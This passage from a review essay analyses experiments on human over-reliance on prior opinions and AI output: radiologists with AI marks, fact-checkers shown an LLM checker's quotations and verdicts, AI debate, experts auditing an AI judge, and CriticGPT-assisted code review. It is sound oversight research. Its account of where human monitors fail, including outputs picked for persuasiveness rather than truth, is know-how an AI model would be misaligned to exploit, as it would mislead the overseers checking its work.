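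The experiment is too small to establish that they did. Each condition of the second study had only 90 readings, so the true ROC area with the number could plausibly be near 0.6. Six readings are too few to draw an ROC curve for one person, so Branch and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into one curve, which may not describe any individual. Their regressions are also less clear than the ROC areas. Without the number, the radiologists' final estimates were about nine percentage points higher for mammograms with cancer than for those without, compared with half a point higher with the number. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

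Radiologists with high first estimates tended to lower them, and those with low first estimates tended to raise them. Branch and colleagues also cite this as a sign that the radiologists were adjusting from an anchor, but it would happen even if the final estimates were unrelated to the first ones, because someone who starts at 90% has little room to go up. Better evidence comes from the second study, where a first estimate ten points higher went with a final estimate about five points higher.

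Asking for an estimate before the mammogram appeared may have strengthened the effect. The radiologists had to guess even when the screen was blank and they had no information to go on. Their final estimates still seemed to shift by about three points for every ten-point difference in the guess, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the effect may therefore come from people wanting to agree with their own earlier answer. Hospital radiologists don't have to commit to an estimate before seeing the image. They also receive reports that contain real information, often with a description they can check against the image, and they have more than a dozen cases in which to learn whether a colleague is reliable. Branch and colleagues call the work a pilot and expect the effect to be subtler under most conditions. The study provides good evidence that a bare verdict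 can outweigh an image, but little evidence of how often this happens.

### Mistakes that pass from one report to the next

In hospitals, the nearest equivalent to giving an AI evaluator earlier reasoning is giving a radiologist an earlier report on the same patient. Radiologists call it "satisfaction of report" or "alliterative error" when a reader relies on such a report and repeats its mistake.

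Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, reviewed 656 delayed diagnoses that a US Army medical centre collected between 2002 and 2010. Radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 196 cases (30%), according to AuntMinnie's trade report on the data, *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*. Two radiologists classified the causes of the errors. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the share due to satisfaction of report at 6%, while Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, put it at 12%. The figures are consistent because Brady's is a share of 1,269 errors and Sorantin's is a share of the 656 cases, which averaged almost two errors each.

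Both figures imply slightly fewer than 80 instances. Even if all of them belonged to repeated misses, reliance on the earlier report would explain only about two fifths of the 196. Many of the others were probably hard to see. A lesion that one radiologist has missed is likely to be fainter than average, so the next radiologist may miss it too, even without reading a report. Brady cites a study by Harvey and colleagues of old mammograms from patients later found to have breast cancer. Reviewers who reread the mammograms blind found signs of cancer in 41% of them, while those who knew about the later findings saw signs in 75%. The blind reviewers, who had no report to mislead them, therefore missed nearly half of the cancers that were visible in hindsight.

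Hindsight also makes it hard to say why a particular radiologist made a mistake. The case report *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a round structure that radiologists misjudged on three successive chest X-rays, although it was plainly visible on each. The report attributes the first mistake to poor judgement and the other two to the influence of the earlier radiology reports. That is plausible, but radiologists who had never seen those earlier reports might have dismissed the structure for the same reason the first one did.

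False alarms can spread in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient with oesophageal cancer whose PET-CT report suggested that a pelvic nodule was a metastasis. The radiologist who read a later MRI scan repeated this diagnosis, although the scan showed typical signs of a nerve tumour.

Reviews like these start from known errors, so they leave out every case in which an earlier report drew attention to something the next radiologist would have missed. They can show that satisfaction of report happens, but not whether radiologists would make fewer mistakes without the reports. Testing this would require an experiment in which radiologists read comparable scans with a correct report, a wrong report or no report.

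### Earlier images as evidence of change

Earlier images are raw evidence that radiologists need to see whether something has grown. In Kim and Mansfield's data, failing to consult earlier examinations accounted for 5% of errors, almost as many as satisfaction of report. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, cite research finding that comparison with previous mammograms markedly improved overall performance and could reduce unnecessary referrals.

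Comparing a new image only with a recent one can hide slow growth, even if no earlier opinion misleads the reader. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, describe a woman whose 2019 mammogram showed a possible distortion of the breast tissue. It looked unchanged since 2016, which would normally be reassuring, but mammograms back to 2011 showed that it had slowly become more distinct. A biopsy found invasive cancer. Zhang and colleagues describe a small lung nodule that a radiologist compared only with the previous scan and reported as unchanged. The full series of scans showed steady growth, and the nodule was a metastasis.

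Another of Chotai's patients had calcium deposits in her right breast, which a radiologist judged benign in 2015. In 2020, a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased in number and looked suspicious, and further tests found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. Comparison with the 2015 image helped reveal the cancer, but the 2015 report could have discouraged the second radiologist from looking for it. A hospital could therefore provide earlier images immediately and delay the reports to protect radiologists from old opinions. Pesapane and Chotai both advise radiologists to form their own view before they read earlier reports.

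### When an AI suggestion is wrong

AI programs now often act as the earlier reader. They may mark a suspicious spot (a location cue) or give the whole image a score or category (a verdict). The best-known experiment on wrong AI verdicts is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it along with other studies of doctors who use AI. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

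*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features. The table shows, in percentages, how readers with different levels of experience did in the two experiments.

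| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 63.3 | 23.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct category for fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. If the figures for right suggestions apply to all 28 of the 40 test mammograms that had them, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion. The AI influenced them, but when they departed from its suggestions, they often did so on mammograms where it was right.

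The mammogram figures compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to unaided readings, so they cannot show exactly how much harm the wrong suggestions did. They are also not catch rates, since a radiologist can choose the wrong category and still send the patient for a biopsy. AI programs also tend to fail on cases that people find hard. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that physicians were less accurate on the cases its AI got wrong, even when they had not seen the AI's answer. Their accuracy on those cases varied little between the forms of assistance and no assistance. Simply comparing their accuracy with right and wrong AI output would therefore have attributed to the AI errors that physicians made without it. Dratsch and colleagues invented their suggestions, so they could spread the wrong ones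 evenly over easy and hard mammograms. If they did, they largely avoided this problem.

The aneurysm experiment has the better comparison because the same readers judged the same scans both ways, but it is small, with only 30 readings in each cell of the table. Its false marks made inexperienced readers more suspicious of harmless features, as one would expect from a lower threshold. However, a mark applies to one spot on one scan, so it doesn't necessarily change how readily the reader flags everything else.

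AI can also mislead readers by leaving an abnormality unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, which indicates over-reliance. The readers' gaze also changed when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the AI affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

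This result is a reason for caution about AI programs that draft the whole report for a radiologist to edit. The radiologist can check a false statement in the draft against the image, but if the program has missed a tumour, there is no sentence to correct. The radiologist then has to find the tumour in the image while most of the report already looks finished.

Radiologists may be no more easily misled by AI than by each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

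AI assistance can improve readers' discrimination even when their catch rate falls. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment in which the catch rate fell from 81% to 75% when readers had AI support. They missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. But the false-alarm rate also fell, from 33% to 14%. Discrimination, measured by d′, therefore rose from 1.32 to 1.75, although readers also became more reluctant to flag. If they had reduced false alarms to 14% through caution alone, they would have caught only about 59% of the cancers. In principle, they could have kept the better discrimination and lowered their threshold for flagging again.

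### Combining an AI prediction with one's own reading

Radiologists can fail to benefit even from an AI that is usually better than they are. In a large experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, each X-ray appeared alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. Most radiologists worked under all four conditions. The AI, CheXpert, estimates the probability of various chest conditions from the X-ray alone. The researchers judged accuracy against the assessments of five chest specialists.

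CheXpert's ROC area was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although it shrank the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought them 4% closer to the standard set by specialists. This comparison may favour the history, because the specialists had read it but had not seen the AI's predictions. However, the results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' answers as the standard.

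The average hides gains in some cases and losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They hurt when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would not have had these losses on average, because they could always ignore the extra information.

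To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule:

log(final odds) = d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

Here d is a weight, unrelated to d′. A Bayesian would give both terms a weight of 1 and calculate the likelihood ratio conditional on what they had already seen. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight than their own reading. They also treated the prediction as independent of their reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. Forensic scientists worry about the same double counting, but here it occurs within one person's judgment.

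A radiologist might notice a shadow, decide that it is only an overlapping rib, and put the chance of disease at 5%. Based on the same shadow, an AI gives a score that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the radiologist treats the score as independent evidence, the odds of disease rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. But among patients whose shadow a radiologist has already explained, the score might be only 1.2 times as common in those with the disease, which would justify a rise to about 6%. If the radiologist distrusts the AI and gives its score half the weight it would deserve as independent evidence, the odds double and the estimate rises to almost 10%, which is still too high.

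The harm comes from double counting, since giving the AI too little weight would by itself only make its predictions less helpful. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not be enough, because it would also magnify the double counting. They would need to judge how much the AI's prediction adds to what they have already noticed, which is difficult when the prediction is a probability with no explanation of what in the image led to it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to do this, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction.

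### AI readers in screening and routine care

The best evidence that AI can help comes from breast screening. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports a catch rate of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a false-alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups. This corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0. However, the trial compared two complete screening procedures, and the AI also decided which mammograms needed two readers. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that radiologists read each mammogram before they saw the AI's marks. The trial therefore cannot show what would have happened if the marks had been visible from the start.

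In another screening study, an AI was the first reader and a radiologist the second, with the AI's result shown to the radiologist in some readings and hidden in others. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had missed the same cancer in 32 of these. In the other 13, the AI flagged the cancer but the radiologist dismissed it, seven times with the AI's result shown and six times with it hidden. These results give no sign that showing a correct flag prevented this kind of miss, though 13 cases are too few to detect a modest benefit.

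Radiologists' reliance on AI can also change as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a hospital system that used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected about half and others almost none. Agreement may have risen because the radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or because they began to check it less carefully.

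Follow-up scans only partly show whether radiologists were right when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. The radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment can also clear a real clot within that time. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring about the system as a whole, but mortality is too coarse a measure to show whether radiologists were still catching the AI's mistakes.

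## Fact-checkers given an AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict

An AI program that reads scans usually gives the radiologist only a mark or a score, but a language model that checks facts can also supply the web pages it found, the passages it relied on and its reasoning. Jain and colleagues tested these parts separately to see which help people judge whether a sentence is accurate and which mislead them. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

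### Leaving the uncertain cases to people

The AI checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, first divides a sentence into claims. For each claim, it searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations from the results, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim does. For example, the checker would split "Strawberries contain vitamin C and provide a significant part of the daily requirement" into two claims. For the second, it might quote one page giving an adult's requirement as 40 mg a day and another giving the vitamin C content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg.

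To measure how confident the checker was in each verdict, Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence. They discarded outputs that broke the required format, which left about 33 per sentence on average, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of remaining outputs that gave this verdict. For example, if 30 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 91%. The score could not fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts. It was fairly well calibrated, meaning that the checker was right about as often as the score implied.

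Over the whole set, the checker was right 87.7% of the time. Raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. These sentences were harder for people too, but people's accuracy fell less than the checker's because the two tend to make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues could therefore do better than either alone by using the raters' votes on these sentences and the checker's verdict on the rest. The 280 sentences make up about 15% of the set, so the 11-point advantage on them raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

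The gain would probably be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off for its good results on these same sentences. The standard of correctness may also favour people slightly, because it was a vote among human fact-checkers, who may make some mistakes that the online raters also make but the model does not.

### Ten groups of raters

In this division of work, people don't see what the checker found. Jain and colleagues then asked whether its output could help people with the sentences it was bad at. They assigned different raters to each of ten conditions. One group had no help, one saw the search results, and one saw those results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the reasoning (always with its quotations), the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw a short debate made up of two outputs, one with arguments that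 the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not. Raters in every group could search the web themselves, and those with help read a warning that the help might be misleading.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, overall and split by whether the checker's verdict was right or wrong.

| Help given | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
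|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | up to 86 | about 45 |

The 45% is an estimate based on the overall figure and the statistical tests. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the other results.

Quotations with search results were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Search results alone brought it to 68.7% and the debate lowered it to 64.9%, but neither figure differed significantly from unaided accuracy. The benefit of quotations is less certain than it looks, because Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help. If none of them worked, there would still be almost a one in five chance of at least one p-value that low.

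The harm from adding conclusions is much better established. When the checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict over-relied on it and did far worse than unaided raters (p < 0.001). They also gained the most when it was right. On sentences where the checker was right only three times in five, these gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether raters discriminated better or shifted their threshold. Jain and colleagues also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so quotations could have raised accuracy partly by making raters more willing to answer.

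### Why quotations mislead less than conclusions

On the 280 sentences, the checker's runs split almost evenly, so its conclusion was only slightly better than a coin toss. Raters did not see the arguments from runs that reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a second model to predict which fact-checks people prefer, then showed raters the output it scored highest among those that agreed with the majority. Selecting outputs this way favours convincing arguments, whether or not their conclusions are true.

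An accurate quotation can help a rater even when the AI's reasoning is wrong. For example, if the AI quotes the right nutrient figure for strawberries but compares it with the wrong daily requirement, a rater who reads the figure can still reach the right answer. A program had also confirmed that each quotation matched the text returned by the search, so raters could at least trust the wording.

The checker picked the quotations on the way to its verdict, though, and may have left out a passage that pointed the other way. When the checker was wrong, raters with quotations were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, so the selection seems to have done little harm. But this comparison covers only about 110 sentences and doesn't rule out a loss of around five points. The selection also made the material useful, since raters who had only the search results took the longest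 over each sentence and gained almost nothing.

When the checker was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence score without its reasoning still did significantly worse than unaided raters. The score was 62% or lower for every sentence the checker got wrong, and the researchers had told raters that they could read it as the chance that the checker was right. A rater who took the score seriously would have given these verdicts very little weight.

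Jain and colleagues define over-reliance by whether the checker's final verdict was right, which misses some of the ways raters can be misled. The checker can misjudge one claim in a sentence and still reach the right verdict because another claim is false. A rater who adopts the mistaken reasoning then also gets the answer right, and Jain and colleagues count this as successful help. For raters who saw only quotations, "checker wrong" refers to a verdict they never saw, and the quotations may have been good.

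The best form of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, reasoning with a verdict would work better than quotations once the AI was right about three quarters of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller forms of help worked better than quotations on sentences with higher confidence scores. But on those sentences, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping.

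Explanations can also reduce how much of the evidence people read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents that they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who were given one.

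The AI's explanations did not measurably impair the fact-checkers' judgement. Participants accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and these differences could be due to chance. If declining to use a verdict counts as flagging it, d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. Perhaps the explanations summarised the documents well enough, or one document was usually enough to settle the claim. Every participant saw the verdict, so the experiment did not test how they would have done with the evidence alone.

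### Arguments for both sides

A debate should protect people from a one-sided argument by also giving them the opposing one. In the DeepMind experiment, it led to little over-reliance, but raters also relied less on the checker when it was right. Two complete arguments for opposite verdicts give a reader little basis for choosing between them, especially on questions where the model's own runs reach different verdicts. The debate was also twice as long as any other form of help, so some raters may have stopped reading. Jain and colleagues had not trained the checker to defend an assigned position, and neither side replied to the other.

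The raters could also look up the same web pages as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

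Carro and colleagues' own experiment used longer exchanges and stronger debaters, and its results favoured debate more. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement, which was false in half of the sessions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

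The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the technology, so the experiment was a hard test of whether debate can correct such a belief. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would produce, so some of the rise could come from participants who gave up a wrong answer without learning which one was right. With roughly a hundred people in the condition, 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. The evidence for debate is stronger when these participants are pooled with others who read a debate before a group discussion, because 61.3% of the pooled answers were right, which guessing would rarely achieve.

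Model judges responded less consistently. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate that helps people may therefore be useless or harmful to an AI judging in their place.

In an approach called evaluative AI, an AI lists points for and against each possible answer but recommends none. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this approach on 450 people in Germany who had to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. For each illegal post, participants chose the provision of German law it broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions.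 Each participant with AI help reported one post where the AI was right and one where the researchers had made it wrong.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a rationale | 46.0% correct | 86.7% correct |
| Arguments for and against | 74.0% correct | 82.0% correct |

The arguments helped a lot when the AI was wrong. The small loss when it was right could be due to chance, though the researchers could not rule out a real one. If both differences are real, a single recommendation gives better results only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Participants also took longer with the arguments, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204. Their written reasons for their reports did not improve, so people can choose the right provision more often without justifying the choice better.

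Part of the difference may come from the highlighting. The interface had already marked the wrong provision for the recommendation group, while the other group had to select a provision themselves. When the AI was meant to be wrong, the researchers also gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and often gave the alternatives only minimal ones. Participants still did well, which suggests that unbalanced arguments are less harmful than an outright recommendation. The benefit was largest when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one. When the wrong provision was plainly irrelevant, many people rejected even a direct recommendation.

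These results seem to contradict the DeepMind debate because the two studies make different comparisons. Sekwenz and colleagues compared two-sided arguments with a recommendation that was wrong half the time, while Jain and colleagues, in the DeepMind study, compared them with no help at all. In both studies, two-sided arguments led to fewer mistakes than a wrong verdict did. The DeepMind experiment also suggests that people may do just as well with neither, at least when they can look things up themselves.

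### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with raters from the same pool, many of whom now had experience of the task. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing raters quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing them the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

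As raters improve, they gain less from the checker's help, probably because they find most of the useful passages without it. They also lose more by following its verdicts, because the checker was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences and was now almost 14 points less accurate than the raters working alone. The drop to 70.0% is what one would expect if raters had replaced their own answer with the checker's verdict about three times in ten.

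The two experiments differed in the sentences shown as well as in how much practice raters had. In the earlier experiment, raters saw only sentences on which the checker's confidence was 75% or lower. In the later one, they rated the whole set, on which the checker was right 87.7% of the time. They could reasonably have learned to trust it on the easy sentences and then trusted it on the hard ones too. If so, the full output became harmful partly because the checker appeared more reliable in the later experiment. An experiment that gave practised raters only the uncertain sentences could separate the two explanations.

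The practice effect also complicates the study's best result. When raters with quotations handled the uncertain sentences and the checker handled the rest, combined accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. This implies that the majority votes were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. But Jain and colleagues had opened that round to everyone who had taken part before, so the raters differed in experience as well as help. In the later experiment, where both groups were practised, combined accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them. Dividing the work by confidence clearly helped in every round, but the added benefit of quotations appeared only with less experienced raters.

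Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. On the sentences that the checker got wrong, unaided raters were right 67% of the time with the bonus and 61% without it. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than unaided raters, even with the bonus. Quotations again caused no detectable over-reliance, but their benefit was no longer statistically significant. Raters who try harder may need the quotations less, as practised raters do.

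### Experts who check a judge's scores

The DeepMind raters were online workers with no special training in fact-checking, and did only one kind of task. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience check an AI judge's assessment of teaching videos. The experts first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's score and rationale for each aspect, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the judge's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable.

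The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. This gives a d′ of 1.13 and a threshold c of 0.72, so they were moderately good at telling errors from sound scores but reluctant to object. The area under the ROC curve, based on their full range of agreement ratings, was 0.77. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, and they caught excessive praise somewhat more often than excessive criticism.

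Checking may be harder in practice than these figures suggest. Dong and colleagues counted a score as sound only if it was within one point of their reference score, and they left out the judge's larger natural errors. The experts had already scored each aspect themselves, so they could notice when the judge's score was far from their own without examining its rationale. Their disagreement may therefore reflect confidence in their first score as much as scrutiny of the judge's rationale.

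The experts rarely revised their own scores after noticing an error in the judge's. They changed 21% of their scores when the judge's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. An expert who had already scored an aspect correctly had nothing to revise after rejecting a wrong score, so the low rate is not necessarily a failure. Of the changes made when the judge's score was a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score. The planted errors misled the experts only occasionally, though people who had not recorded a score beforehand might have been easier to sway.

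The experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's output, on the aspects where the researchers had not altered it. The judge may have helped less than this drop suggests. No group scored the videos a second time without the judge's output, so the experts might have improved anyway. The reference score also came from a single researcher who had read the judge's comments, which would favour experts who moved towards those comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against several kinds of consensus among the experts' original scores.

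The judge did find at least one error that all 12 experts had missed. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, but it happens earlier, in interphase. The experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge it. The judge's comment gave that expert a specific statement to look up.

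## Human reviewers given a model's critique

Critiques like the judge's comment on meiosis give a reviewer something specific to check. But a reviewer given a list of faults may also assume that someone has already searched the work, and spend time checking the list rather than looking for other faults. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can plant bugs and count how many of them reviewers find.

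### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from contractors, who sometimes called an answer flawless when it contained errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to help the contractors with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of ChatGPT's answers.

To produce the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which excluded obvious bugs. The same contractors, who knew what the bug was, then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

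CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. In another test, contractors received a review form filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

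The assisted contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques than unaided ones, leaving out clear and severe problems less often, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They invented fewer faults and raised fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone, though more than unaided contractors did. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found most of the problems, while people improved the critiques mainly by removing bad comments. All the code in this test contained a bug that an earlier rater had noticed, so the results don't show how often a critique would lead reviewers to reject sound code.

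### Completeness and invented faults

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention any given bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each answer, their system generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. Suppose that each of 100 programs has one serious bug. A cautious critic makes two comments per program and finds 50 of the bugs, while a thorough one makes five comments per program and finds 80. The cautious critic also makes 150 wrong or trivial comments, and the thorough one makes 420. That is nine more useless comments for each additional bug found. A reviewer who has to dismiss so many comments may stop reading them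 carefully.

Changing the bonus trades misses for false alarms, as moving a flagging threshold does. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments improved on this trade-off. At a given level of comprehensiveness, their critiques contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT produced alone at any setting, so they could evidently tell some of the real bugs from the invented ones. But McAleese and colleagues did not report separate results for wrong critiques, so the experiment cannot show how often an invented fault misled someone who would otherwise have judged the code correctly.

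CriticGPT was also run on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This fourfold difference overstates how much reading a critique helps a reviewer, because the contractors with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Those answers probably contained more errors than the rest, and a contractor might have found some of them without a critique. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have contributed to the 24%. A fairer test would give the flagged answers to contractors both with and without the critiques.

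### What reviewers add to a list of faults

Contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added their own. This is compatible with narrowed search, where people stop looking once they have dealt with the comments they were given, but doesn't prove it. The contractors may have searched the whole program and found nothing new, which is quite possible because CriticGPT caught so much more than they did. They may also have deleted some correct comments, which would have offset some of the bugs they added to the critique.

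Tufano and colleagues' experiment with 29 developers tests this more directly, because it also shows what reviewers find unaided. The developers reviewed some programs alone, some with a ChatGPT review, and some with a list of all the planted faults. The researchers wrote this list and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated. Each condition had 24 reviews, and every row of the table except the fourth gives averages per review.

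| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | List of all planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers who received the complete list added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. Unaided developers typically found about half of the four planted faults, so roughly 5.7 of their 7.7 issues were other problems. The two groups therefore found about the same number of issues beyond the planted faults.

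The effect of ChatGPT's review is less clear. The review mentioned 42% of the planted faults, but developers who started from it found no more than the 50% found by unaided developers. They would have found about 71% if they had searched as well as they would have without the review and if their misses had been unrelated to ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT may have found mostly easy faults that the developers would have caught anyway, in which case even a full search would have found few faults beyond those in the review. In the researchers' regression, the review made practically no difference to the odds of finding a planted fault, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double, so the experiment is too small to rule out either a useful gain or a serious loss.

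Developers given a review also commented on fewer distinct lines as a group, although each developer's review covered about as many lines as an unaided one. Some of this overlap was inevitable, because developers reviewing the same program started from the same comments and kept most of them. The lines they commented on are also only a rough guide to the lines they read. Still, the overlap matters to a team that relies on several reviewers to notice different things. In one program, three unaided developers raised a total of eight issues in places that neither of the other two mentioned, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues.

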